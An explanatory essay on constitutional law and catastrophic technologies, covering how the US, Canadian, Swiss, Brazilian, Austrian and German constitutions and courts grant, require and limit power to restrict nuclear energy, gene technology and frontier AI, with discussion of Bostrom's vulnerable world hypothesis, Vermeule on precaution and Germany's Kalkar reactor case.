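# Constitutional powers to restrict technologies that could cause catastrophes, and the limits courts enforce

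## Why catastrophic technologies are a problem for constitutional law

Constitutional law sets out what a government may do, what it must do, and what it may not do to the people it governs. Legislatures license power stations and ban certain experiments, and courts decide whether those measures are constitutional. A few technologies strain this arrangement because they carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance, possibly small, of irreversible harm to very large numbers of people. Nuclear energy is the oldest case. Genetic engineering came later, and lawmakers now argue about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached.

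Catastrophic technologies pose a problem of evidence for constitutional law because courts usually judge a restriction by harm that people have already suffered or are about to suffer. If a factory poisons a river and residents fall ill, the state shuts the outflow, and a judge can weigh the illness against the owner's loss. American free speech law makes this approach a rule. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause an imminent violation and is likely to succeed. A state that waited for comparable proof about an engineered pathogen might get it only after people had died, so it has to act on a forecast that may be poor. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, imagines an agency head whose scientists report a substantial risk of enormous harm from a new technology but cannot quantify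 it precisely.

In *Judicial Doctrine as Risk Regulation*, Kent and Denning (2015) distinguish risk in the strict sense, where officials know the possible outcomes and the odds of each, from uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but not the odds, and from ignorance, where they know neither. A court can review a decision about risk by checking the arithmetic, but it has much less to check when the decision was made under uncertainty.

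Waiting to learn more about a technology's harms can make the technology harder to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, discusses a dilemma described by the British historian of science David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows its harms well enough to choose the right controls. By the time people do, too many of them have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. The article treats this as only a tendency. Its main counterexample is nuclear power, because competent operators run a small number of plants and engineers build several layers of protection into each one. Control has been less successful where the capability is diffuse and hard to define.

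### Power, duty and limit

Constitutional provisions can affect a dangerous technology in three separate ways. Some grant power, for example by letting a national legislature regulate trade or atomic energy. Some require the state to use its power. Under a duty to protect, which German law has developed furthest, the state must guard people's lives against dangers that others create. Others limit power, mainly through rights such as free speech and privacy. Granting and limiting power are the more familiar functions, and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule begins *The Constitution of Risk* (2014) by observing that constitutions both create and empower government and constrain majorities. Because the three functions are separate, a government might have the power to ban a class of experiments but no duty to do so, and might still lose in court because its ban also covered harmless research.

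Lawyers discuss these powers and limits in a fairly small set of terms.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Standing power | A permanent legal authority to restrict something, which officials use without declaring an emergency | A fire inspector may close a restaurant with blocked exits on any day of the year |
| Emergency power | An exceptional authority that a declared emergency switches on and that should end with it | After a flood, a governor declares an emergency and closes the roads into a town |
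| Proportionality | A test under which a court asks whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, helps achieve it, goes no further than necessary, and is worth its cost to rights | A town that wants quiet nights bans loudspeakers after eleven; a ban on all music would go too far |
| Strict scrutiny | The hardest US test: a law must serve a compelling interest and fit it narrowly | A city forbids posters that criticise the mayor, and will almost certainly lose |
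| Intermediate scrutiny | A US test that requires an important interest and a law that does not burden much more speech than needed | A city caps the volume of concerts in a park, whatever the songs are about |
| Rational-basis review | The easiest US test: a law needs only a rational link to a legitimate purpose | A city taxes restaurant meals and groceries at different rates |
| Narrow tailoring | The requirement that a restriction fit its purpose closely and reach little beyond it | To keep leaflets off the pavement, a city fines people who drop them and leaves alone the people who hand them out |
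| Prior restraint | A government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication | A newspaper must show its pages to the police before printing |
| Deference | A court's practice of accepting another body's judgment on a question instead of deciding it afresh | A judge accepts the highway engineers' figure for the weight a bridge can carry |

Kent and Denning place the American tests on a range from near-total deference to a near-conclusive presumption that the government has acted unconstitutionally. Rational-basis review is at the deferential end, and prior restraint is close to the other. On their account, a case's place on the range depends on how likely judges think officials are to violate a constitutional principle in that area. The tests are therefore a way of regulating the risk that the government will act unconstitutionally.

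### Missed disasters and pretexts

A constitution can fail by leaving the state too weak or too slow to stop a disaster, or by letting officials use the fear of disaster as a pretext to act against critics, rivals or unpopular groups.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to organise a party that would teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. It used a formula from the appeals judge Learned Hand, under which courts ask whether "the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech. This formula weighs expected harm, or gravity multiplied by probability, so it allows governments to act against a catastrophic risk long before the harm is likely. But it also allows almost any restriction when the possible harm is large enough, since a one-in-a-million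 chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 8,000. Because nobody can check the probability, an official can justify a restriction just by asserting a large enough disaster.

*Brandenburg*, by contrast, requires imminence. *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule's chapter in the same book, links this requirement to what the free speech scholar Vincent Blasi called the pathological perspective, the view that judges should write speech-protective rules for the periods when intolerance is at its worst, so that the rules hold when officials most want to break them. The chapter also cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer for the point that strong speech protection may keep the government from taking precautions against an uncertain but catastrophic attack.

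Officials acting in good faith can also restrict a technology too much. In the 1970s, many people saw nuclear power as the leading example of an unmanageable catastrophic risk. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident, and about 4,000 early deaths from cancer were projected among the some five million people exposed. The article compares these figures with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone. Strict precautions are part of the reason nuclear power's record is good, so the comparison does not prove that the early fears were foolish. But it does show that restricting one danger can leave people exposed to another that is less dramatic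 and kills more of them.

### Bostrom's case for preventive power

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the strongest argument that failing to prevent a disaster is a worse error than restricting a technology unnecessarily. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No ball can be put back, because a technology cannot be uninvented.

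Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard persuades President Roosevelt to ban research in nuclear physics. Bostrom assumes that the Supreme Court "could somehow find a way" to uphold the ban, but this passes over a legal problem. The government could not publicly explain why it had closed the physics departments without spreading the recipe, so a court would have to review the ban in secret or take the government's word. In the story, the ban fails anyway because excluded students work out the reason for it and scientists abroad make the same discovery.

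The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups within their territory from doing things that are highly illegal;
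- no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems;
- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

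Some of the paper's vulnerabilities involve states tempted to strike first, pollution by millions of people, or accidents. Domestic constitutional law matters most for the kind in the bomb story, where mass destruction becomes easy for individuals. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a capability and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a country of 100 million, that is more than a hundred people. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere, and censorship fails once somebody else rediscovers the method. On this argument, the remaining option is preventive policing good enough to catch practically every attempt.

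In the system Bostrom describes, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. Software interprets the sound and pictures in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. It would have to exist before anyone discovered an easily made weapon, because the weapon could be used within hours or days of its discovery. Bostrom suggests that a state might build the system and hold most of it in reserve.

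No version of this would survive the tests in the table as courts now apply them, and changing the details of the tag would not resolve the conflict. Narrow tailoring requires the state to focus on the people who present the danger, but Bostrom's premise is that nobody can identify them beforehand, so everyone has to wear the tag. He also does not treat constitutional rights as a fixed boundary. He compares a country that refused such safeguards because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, since other countries would bear the danger.

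Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance invites tyranny. It could help a despotic regime survive rebellion or let an intolerant majority police private life. He calls even a system kept in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later activate it. Bostrom answers that the design could require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a cruder one begun in panic. Both answers are conjectures about institutions that nobody has built. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts the trend toward easier mass destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance to deal with it.

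Bostrom does not say whether the surveillance would be worth having overall. His argument gives a reason for it, but the strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and nobody has a good estimate of that. For the near term, the paper suggests milder measures, such as licences for amateur biology, background checks in some laboratories, and having DNA synthesis done by a few closely monitored providers. These measures raise far fewer constitutional problems.

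### Vermeule and the government as the danger

Another tradition starts from the opposite fear, that officials will abuse their power. Vermeule argues in *Precautionary Constitutionalism* that much constitutional thinking guards against this abuse with the reasoning of the precautionary principle. Under that principle, lack of scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to delay protection against serious harm. In its strictest form, it keeps a new drug or reactor out of use until somebody shows that it is safe. Applied to the state, the same reasoning supports withholding or limiting a power because officials might abuse it.

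The Antifederalists, who opposed ratification of the US Constitution in the 1780s, offer the purest examples of precautionary thinking about constitutions. One of them, writing as Brutus, held as an axiom that the people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that would harm the people if done. This rule ignores how likely the harm is. David Hume had earlier advised constitution-makers to assume that every man is a knave, which Vermeule reads as planning for the worst case whatever people are really like. Judicial review can be defended in the same way. Letting courts as well as legislatures block a law means fewer violations of rights get through, and defenders accept that judges will sometimes protect rights too much. Kent and Denning see strict scrutiny as the closest American law comes to a general precautionary principle, because it makes the government prove that its law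 is safe for the constitution.

When a government proposes to ban a technology based on a forecast, these two kinds of precaution conflict. People who fear the technology want its makers to prove it is safe, while those who fear the state want officials to prove the ban is necessary. Neither side can prove much under uncertainty, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will usually lose.

Vermeule rejects constitutional precaution as a general method, and *Optimizing Constitutionalism* sets out the objections, many of them from the founding-era dispute over standing armies. Antifederalists wanted to forbid a permanent army in peacetime because a ruler might turn it on the people. Alexander Hamilton replied that such a ban would be futile, since Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had both raised troops when insurrections broke out. It would also create a new danger by stopping the country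 from preparing for an invasion it could see coming. And it might bring on the tyranny it was meant to prevent. *Federalist* No. 20 argues that tyranny has perhaps more often grown out of powers seized in a crisis, under a constitution too weak to supply them, than out of ample powers lawfully granted. Vermeule adds that remedies after the fact, such as suits against officials, can make some advance precautions unnecessary.

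That last argument needs care when the harm would be catastrophic. A court can compensate the owner of a laboratory that officials closed for no good reason, but not the millions killed by a pandemic. This favours granting the preventive power, at least for measures that a later decision can reverse. Universal surveillance is a harder case, because a government might be able to use it to prevent that later decision.

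Vermeule recommends replacing precaution with what the economist Albert Hirschman called the mature position, which weighs the dangers of acting and of not acting together. The chapter uses a formula from the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, in which the best rule maximises ΔTR − ΔCR, where ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risks. For a law on dangerous pathogens, ΔTR would be the fall in the chance of a catastrophe, and ΔCR would cover abuse by officials and lost medical research. A power can then be worth having even if officials sometimes abuse it. The Supreme Court justice Joseph Story had already drawn the practical conclusion about armies in his 1833 commentary on the Constitution, which was "to check the undue exercise of the power, not to withhold it".

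In the review *A Fox in the Hedges*, Jonathan Turley is not persuaded that precautionary constitutional rules should be abandoned. He notes how often Vermeule returns to the possibility that limits on presidents provoke them to abuse power, which Vermeule's own book calls remote. The formula is also weak in practice because both of its terms are guesses for a new technology, and in an emergency the officials who want the power will do much of the guessing. A fixed rule is cruder but harder for officials to argue their way out of. Vermeule does allow that an even-handed assessment may support firm precautions in particular areas.

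*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), a recent proposal for governing AI, comes close to Story's advice. It rejects both a strict precautionary ban on advanced AI and leaving the matter to the market. Winter and Bullock want governments to acquire expertise, information and flexible legal authority now, but to avoid heavy regulation until the need for it is clear. They argue that building this capacity takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Bostrom makes the same argument about timing, though the capacity he discusses is surveillance by camera. Winter and Bullock count mostly public spending as the downside of preparing. Under Vermeule's method, they would also have to count the risk that officials will misuse flexible authority, which depends a good deal on how the legislature words the grant.

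## Where the power to restrict a technology comes from

A legislature can give an agency only powers that the legislature itself has. This matters in federal countries, where the national parliament usually has a list of powers and the states, provinces or cantons keep the rest. Some constitutions name a dangerous technology, or a class of risk, and make the national government responsible for it. Others contain only broad powers, such as a power over trade, and lawyers have to argue that a new danger falls within one of them.

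### Clauses that name a technology

Brazil, Switzerland, Austria and Germany have all written nuclear energy into their constitutions. Brazil's constitution dates from 1988 and Switzerland's from 1999. Austria has a short separate act of constitutional rank, the *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1999), published in its law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt. The nuclear clause of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, appears on the German environment ministry (BMUV) page *Constitution and laws*.

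| Provision | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, art. 21 XXIII | "for peaceful purposes and subject to approval by the National Congress" | Forbids military nuclear activity, requires Congress to approve the rest, and makes operators liable without fault |
| Brazil, art. 225 §1 V | "techniques, methods or substances which represent a risk to life" | Requires the government to control their production, sale and use |
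| Brazil, art. 225 §6 | Reactor sites "defined in federal law" | Forbids a nuclear power plant anywhere else |
| Switzerland, art. 90 | "responsible for legislation in the field of nuclear energy" | Permits the federal parliament to legislate for or against nuclear power |
| Switzerland, art. 119 | "All forms of cloning" are "unlawful" | Forbids cloning and changes to the genes of human reproductive cells and embryos; requires laws on other uses of human genetic material |
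| Switzerland, art. 120 | "protected against the misuse of gene technology" | Requires laws on the genetic material of animals, plants and other organisms |
| Austria, § 2 | Fission power plants "dürfen in Österreich nicht errichtet werden" (may not be built in Austria) | Forbids building them, and forbids starting up any that already exist |
| Germany, art. 73 no. 14 | "protection against hazards arising from the release of nuclear energy" | Permits only the federal parliament to legislate on this and on nuclear energy generally |

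Article 90 and the German clause determine who legislates on nuclear power but leave the policy open. In 1990 Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants, which remains in the constitution as a transitional provision that barred new licences until 23 September 2000. In 2017 they approved an ordinary statute that stopped new plants again, though Article 90 would equally have supported a law to build them. Germany passed its Atomic Energy Act in 1959 to make nuclear power possible and changed the law to end it after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The last German reactors closed in April 2023, according to *40 Jahre nach Tschernobyl* (2026), a dossier by the Austrian parliament's administration, the Parlamentsdirektion. The German states license and inspect the plants on behalf of the federal government. *The Basic Law*, a page on a joint federal and state portal, explains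 that the federal government supervises whether the states' decisions are sensible as well as lawful.

Brazil's nuclear clauses are more detailed, since the drafters had a particular industry in mind and could fit the controls to it. Only the federal legislature may legislate on nuclear activities, unless a supplementary law lets the states deal with specific questions. The federal government has a monopoly over the mining, enrichment and reprocessing of nuclear ores. Controls on radioisotopes, which hospitals and farms use in small amounts, are lighter, and private parties may sell and use them with a permit.

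Article 225 is much wider, because it covers a class of risk. Its "techniques, methods or substances" could include an engineered virus or an AI model, though the drafters of 1988 had neither in mind. Read literally, it also covers ordinary tools such as kitchen knives. The article does not specify how large a risk must be to require control or what form the control should take, so the Brazilian Congress has to decide both. Congress did so for genetic engineering in the Biosafety Law of 2005, which also relies on a separate duty in article 225 to control organisations that manipulate genetic material.

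The Austrian act gave parliament no new power. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up the country's only nuclear power station, newly built at Zwentendorf. The Parlamentsdirektion puts the vote against at 50.5 per cent, on a turnout of 64 per cent. Parliament banned fission power by ordinary statute the next month. *Bericht und Antrag des Verfassungsausschusses* (1999), the report of the constitutional committee of the Nationalrat, the lower house, explains why the ban was repeated in the constitution. A constitutional act needs a two-thirds majority, so a later parliament would need equally broad support to abandon the policy. The act therefore protects from ordinary majorities a decision that voters first made by about one percentage point, although by 1999 Chernobyl had hardened Austrian opinion against nuclear power and the committee was unanimous.

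The ban on nuclear weapons in the same act does add an obligation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Austria to make or possess nuclear weapons, but the Nationalrat committee pointed out that, unlike the convention on biological weapons, it does not oblige Austria to prevent others from keeping them on its territory. Section 1 of the act creates that obligation, which applies even to a foreign power's weapons passing through. Another section requires the legislature to ensure, as far as possible, that compensation for nuclear accidents can be enforced against foreign operators. The Austrian constitution has no force in Czechia and Hungary, where the reactors that worry Austrians most are located.

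Technology clauses can go out of date. Austria's drafters defined the forbidden power station by its physical process, nuclear fission, so the ban covers any future fission reactor, however safe, but not fusion. A popular petition, *Energieangebot erweitern*, asks parliament to narrow the ban to the fission of uranium and its products, and to allow the development and operation of new nuclear technologies. Such petitions do not bind parliament, and the change would again need two thirds of the votes.

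Swiss voters adopted the wording of the constitutional ban on altering embryos in 1992, some twenty years before the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The ban covers CRISPR without amendment because it forbids an act rather than a particular tool. But it also forbids a doctor to correct a lethal mutation in an embryo, even if that became safe. For farming, voters approved a clause in November 2005 that banned genetically modified crops and livestock for five years, and parliament has since extended the ban several times by ordinary statute.

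### American powers over trade, treaties and public health

The United States Constitution, drafted in 1787, mentions none of these technologies. Of the powers it lists for Congress, the most useful is the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Since the New Deal the Supreme Court has read this power to include local activity if the combined effect of everyone who does it on interstate trade is substantial. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) the Court upheld a penalty on an Ohio farmer who had exceeded his wheat quota, although he meant to use the surplus on his own farm. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) it let Congress forbid marijuana that patients grew at home for themselves, because home-grown supplies could undermine federal control of the national market.

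These cases would strongly support a licensing law for commercial DNA synthesis or frontier models, since companies sell both across state lines. Congress would have a harder time regulating an amateur who grows a dangerous pathogen at home with no plan to sell it. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, partly because possessing a gun is not an economic activity. *Raich* suggests that Congress could still regulate the amateur as part of a comprehensive scheme for regulating pathogens. A criminal ban on possession that was not part of such a scheme would be easier to challenge.

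Treaties can also give Congress power to restrict a technology. The president makes treaties with the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and Congress can pass laws to carry them out. Early in the twentieth century, lower courts struck down a federal statute protecting migratory birds as beyond Congress's powers. The United States then made a treaty to protect the birds with Britain, acting for Canada, and in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) the Supreme Court upheld a new statute that implemented it. On this reasoning, a treaty on pathogens or AI could allow Congress to impose domestic controls that would otherwise exceed its powers. Such a treaty could not override the Bill of Rights, as a plurality of the Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957).

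*Bond v. United States* (2014) tested how far a treaty can extend federal power into ordinary crime. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that a close friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. On at least 24 occasions, she spread two toxic chemicals on the woman's car door, mailbox and doorknob, causing one minor burn on the woman's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. On a plain reading, she had used a chemical weapon, because the statute covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its chemical action on living processes, unless it is used for a peaceful purpose.

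All nine justices voted to overturn her conviction, but for different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided deciding what the treaty power allows. He held that courts should not read a federal statute to cover local crimes, which the states normally punish, unless Congress has clearly said so. In his view, preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard". Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought that the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional as applied to her.

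The majority left the statute in force against terrorism, assassination and acts that could cause mass suffering, so *Bond* did little to weaken the control of catastrophic risk. But it creates a problem for laws meant to stop a catastrophe early, because a person assembling a weapon may at first look much like someone with an unusual collection of household chemicals. Courts may read a statute that covers both narrowly, as the majority did in *Bond*. The government had also told the trial court that it was not relying on the commerce power, so its case rested entirely on the treaty.

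The states have a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their people, so they do not need a listed power. The leading case is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to be vaccinated under a state statute. Henning Jacobson refused and was fined five dollars. He argued that the order violated his liberty and offered evidence that vaccination was harmful. The Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. It held that a community may protect itself against an epidemic, and that the legislature may choose between competing medical theories. It said courts should intervene if a measure has "no real or substantial relation" to public health or is "beyond all question, a plain, palpable invasion" of rights.

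*Jacobson* helps a state when scientists disagree, but it is weaker authority for acting on a forecast, because smallpox was already spreading in Cambridge and doctors had a century of experience with the vaccine. The case also predates the modern tests for restrictions on speech and religion. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the Court applied its ordinary test for religious discrimination and blocked New York's pandemic limits on attendance at worship. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that *Jacobson* gave no reason to relax that test.

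Federal law can also displace the police power. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), but only because it accepted that California was worried about the cost of unfinished waste disposal. Congress had reserved the regulation of radiation safety to the federal government, so California could not have barred the plants to prevent a meltdown.

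### Canada's power over matters of national concern

Canada's constitution divides most subjects between the federal Parliament and the provinces. Section 91 of the Constitution Act, 1867 also lets Parliament make laws for the "Peace, Order, and good Government of Canada" on matters that the provinces do not control. One branch of this power applies in emergencies and supports only temporary laws. Another gives Parliament permanent power over matters of national concern.

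In *Ontario Hydro* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether provincial or federal labour law applied to workers at nuclear power stations run by Ontario Hydro, a utility owned by the province. Parliament had already brought nuclear works under federal control by declaring them to be for the general advantage of Canada. The court held, by four to three, that federal law applied. Justice La Forest found that atomic energy was also a matter of national concern, a separate basis for federal control, because it was mostly extra-provincial and international in character. The dissenters accepted federal authority over nuclear safety but thought that ordinary labour relations fell outside it. Judges who agree that the federal government may regulate a technology can therefore still disagree about how much related activity it may regulate.

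In the 2021 carbon pricing reference, the Court set out how a government proves national concern. The government must first show that the matter concerns the whole country enough to justify considering the doctrine. The matter must then be specific, identifiable and different in kind from what provinces regulate. The provinces must also be unable to deal with it themselves, and one province's failure to cooperate must be enough to defeat the others' efforts and cause grave consequences outside its borders. Finally, the court weighs the benefit of federal control against the loss of provincial autonomy.

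Six of the nine judges found that a national minimum price on greenhouse gas emissions met this test. They called climate change "a grave threat to humanity's future", but the seriousness of the threat was not enough to pass the test. The majority defined the federal matter narrowly, as minimum standards for the price of emissions, because a general federal power over emissions would have extended to most of the economy. Justice Côté accepted the majority's version of the test but dissented from the result because she thought the statute gave the cabinet too much freedom to rewrite the scheme. Justices Brown and Rowe thought the provinces already had the authority to price carbon.

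One part of the test favors a federal law on frontier models, because if a single province let a company train or release a dangerous model, strict laws in the other provinces would not protect anyone. Distinctness would be harder to show, since businesses and hospitals use AI for work that provinces have always regulated. A law limited to the most capable models would be much more likely to meet the test than a general law on AI.

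### Why officials still need a statute

A constitutional power lets a legislature act, but officials usually can't use it until the legislature passes a law. Austria's ban on reactors is unusual because it applies directly, though it still leaves compensation to the legislature. Switzerland's *Federal Act on Non-Human Gene Technology* (2003) turns article 120 of the constitution into rules that an agency can apply. Its preamble also cites constitutional articles on the environment, agriculture and dangerous organisms, so the federal parliament would have had some authority over gene technology even without a clause that named it.

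The U.S. Supreme Court enforced the need for a statute in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court ordered the mills returned because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to seize them. Agencies are in a weaker position than the president because they have only the authority that Congress gives them.

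The major questions doctrine also requires an agency to point to "clear congressional authorization" when it claims a power of great economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had used a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act to set emission limits that would move electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The section let the agency choose the "best system of emission reduction", which a majority held was too vague to support restructuring the power industry. Earlier that year, the Court had blocked a federal rule requiring vaccination or weekly tests for about 84 million workers, although the agency relied on a workplace safety statute and the country was in a pandemic. In 2026 the Court held that a statute on economic emergencies did not authorise tariffs.

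Judges disagree about how strict the major questions doctrine is. Justice Gorsuch thinks it protects Congress's exclusive right to make the law, which implies that courts should reject some readings that ordinary interpretation would allow. Justice Barrett treats it as common sense about context. She compares an agency to a babysitter who is given a credit card and asked to make sure the children have fun. Few parents would think they had authorised a trip to an out-of-town amusement park, even though it would be fun. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, argued that Congress uses broad words on purpose because it knows it cannot foresee every problem an agency will meet.

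No clear statute exists for licensing frontier models. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveyed American laws that might support a system for tracking and licensing advanced AI and the hardware used to make it, and found that they could not support the whole system. Export rules already required licences for some software and hardware, and the Defense Production Act let the president collect information from industry. The Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosure of data about nuclear weapons, and the laws on biological and chemical weapons punish people who knowingly develop such weapons. Each of these laws covers some conduct involving AI, but none was written to make developers seek approval before training a model.

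Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion from the major questions doctrine. They argue that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require approval for advanced models. This is probably right, because the majority in *West Virginia* was troubled by the stretching of an old statute to cover a new industry. The drawback is that Congress often legislates after a disaster. Mark and Scher give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They also warn that once an agency has authority, ordinary rule-making may be too slow to keep up with AI.

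### Choosing between named and general powers

A constitutional clause that names a technology is useful mainly because it prevents disputes over who may restrict it. No Brazilian company can plausibly claim that Congress lacks authority over nuclear reactors, while Canadian governments litigated for years over the power to price carbon. Avoiding such disputes matters most when the danger is urgent, because a company that contests the power can ask a court to suspend the law until it rules.

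General powers are better for technologies that nobody has foreseen. The commerce clause covered nuclear power in the 1940s and would cover most of the AI industry now, without a constitutional amendment. Its reach is less certain over amateurs who sell nothing and crimes that look local, which may account for much of the danger from catastrophic technologies. The major questions doctrine also limits this flexibility. Congress may have a power wide enough for any new technology, but it still has to describe in a statute what the agency may do. American law therefore in effect names technologies in statutes, which Congress can change by a simple majority in each house with the president's signature.

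A clause that names a technology ages worse if it is hard to amend. In Switzerland, 100,000 citizens can force a vote on a constitutional amendment, and voters revise the text often. An American amendment needs two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states, so a mistake about technology could last for generations. If a constitution lists nuclear energy and genetics, a lawyer can also argue, perhaps wrongly, that its drafters meant to leave other technologies alone. The Swiss constitution has no article on AI, so a federal law to license it would have to draw on several general articles, such as those on health and private economic activity.

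Brazil's article 225 avoids that inference by describing the danger without naming a technology. This wording is less precise, so a company resisting a control could still dispute whether its product posed a risk to life. The article not only allows the government to control such risks but requires it to, so a citizen may ask what happens if the government does nothing.

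## When a constitution obliges the state to restrict

People usually go to a constitutional court over restrictions on themselves, but a duty to protect lets them complain that the government has restricted someone else too little. The German Basic Law does not state this duty explicitly. Its Article 2 gives everyone a right to life and physical integrity, originally as a defence against the state. In a 1975 judgment on abortion, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state must also protect life against danger from other people. Three years later, the court considered what constitutional protection required of a law that licensed nuclear reactors.

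### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 the licensing authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder makes plutonium from a form of uranium that cannot sustain a chain reaction, and can make more fuel than it burns. Plutonium can also be used in bombs, and the liquid sodium that cools the reactor catches fire in air.

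The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. A local court dismissed the claim, but the appeal court for North Rhine-Westphalia doubted the statute itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 dealt with nuclear installations in general, and parliament had never said that it accepted the specific risks of breeders. The appeal court feared that a plutonium industry would endanger people's freedom as well as their safety. It objected that the Act's licensing provision, insofar as it allowed breeders, breached the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law (*Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, 1978). It referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

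The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the provision in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). It agreed that parliament must make the essential decisions itself, especially where a policy affects basic rights, and that permitting nuclear power was such a decision. But it held that parliament had made that decision in 1959 and that the Act also covered breeders. Parliament had not yet examined breeder technology or its waste, which the court accepted because Kalkar was only a prototype. A decision on industrial use would come in the 1990s at the earliest.

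The German judges thus accepted a general statute as authority for a reactor type that the legislators who passed it had hardly considered. An American court applying the major questions doctrine might well have asked for clearer authority.

### An open standard and the risk that remains

The Atomic Energy Act did not state how thick a reactor's walls must be. It required "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The farmer's side could object that nobody can tell from these words what a reactor has to withstand. The Federal Constitutional Court compared three ways of writing a technical standard:

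- A law can refer to generally recognised technical rules. Officials and judges then only have to find out what most practising engineers think, but the rules lag behind new technology.
- A law can refer to the state of the art, which keeps up better because a method need not be generally accepted. Courts then have more trouble establishing the facts.
- A law can refer to existing scientific knowledge as well as technology, as the Atomic Energy Act did. This is the most demanding formula.

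In *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (2013), the environmental lawyer Gerd Winter explains how strict the third formula is. If a precaution is scientifically necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, the authorities must refuse the licence. They must consider dissenting scientific views as well as mainstream ones, and they must refuse a licence to an operator who cannot supply enough safety information.

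The court thought that fixed rules would make people less safe, because the rules would stay the same while knowledge improved. It called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". The drawback is that the agency, and ultimately the courts, must decide what level of safety is enough. The judges accepted this because an agency can adjust safety measures faster than parliament can.

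The Act allowed a reactor to be licensed even if nobody could exclude an accident with absolute certainty, and the court held that the public must bear the residual risk that remains after the required precautions. It reasoned that demanding absolute safety would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out every technology that needs a licence. The court used "practical reason" to set the boundary between the risks that must be prevented and those the public must bear, a standard critics found vague.

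The court was clearer that the graver the possible harm, the lower its probability must be before an agency may license the plant. The US Supreme Court combined gravity and probability in the same way in *Dennis*, but there a graver feared harm made it easier to punish speakers, whereas at Kalkar it obliged the operator to take more precautions.

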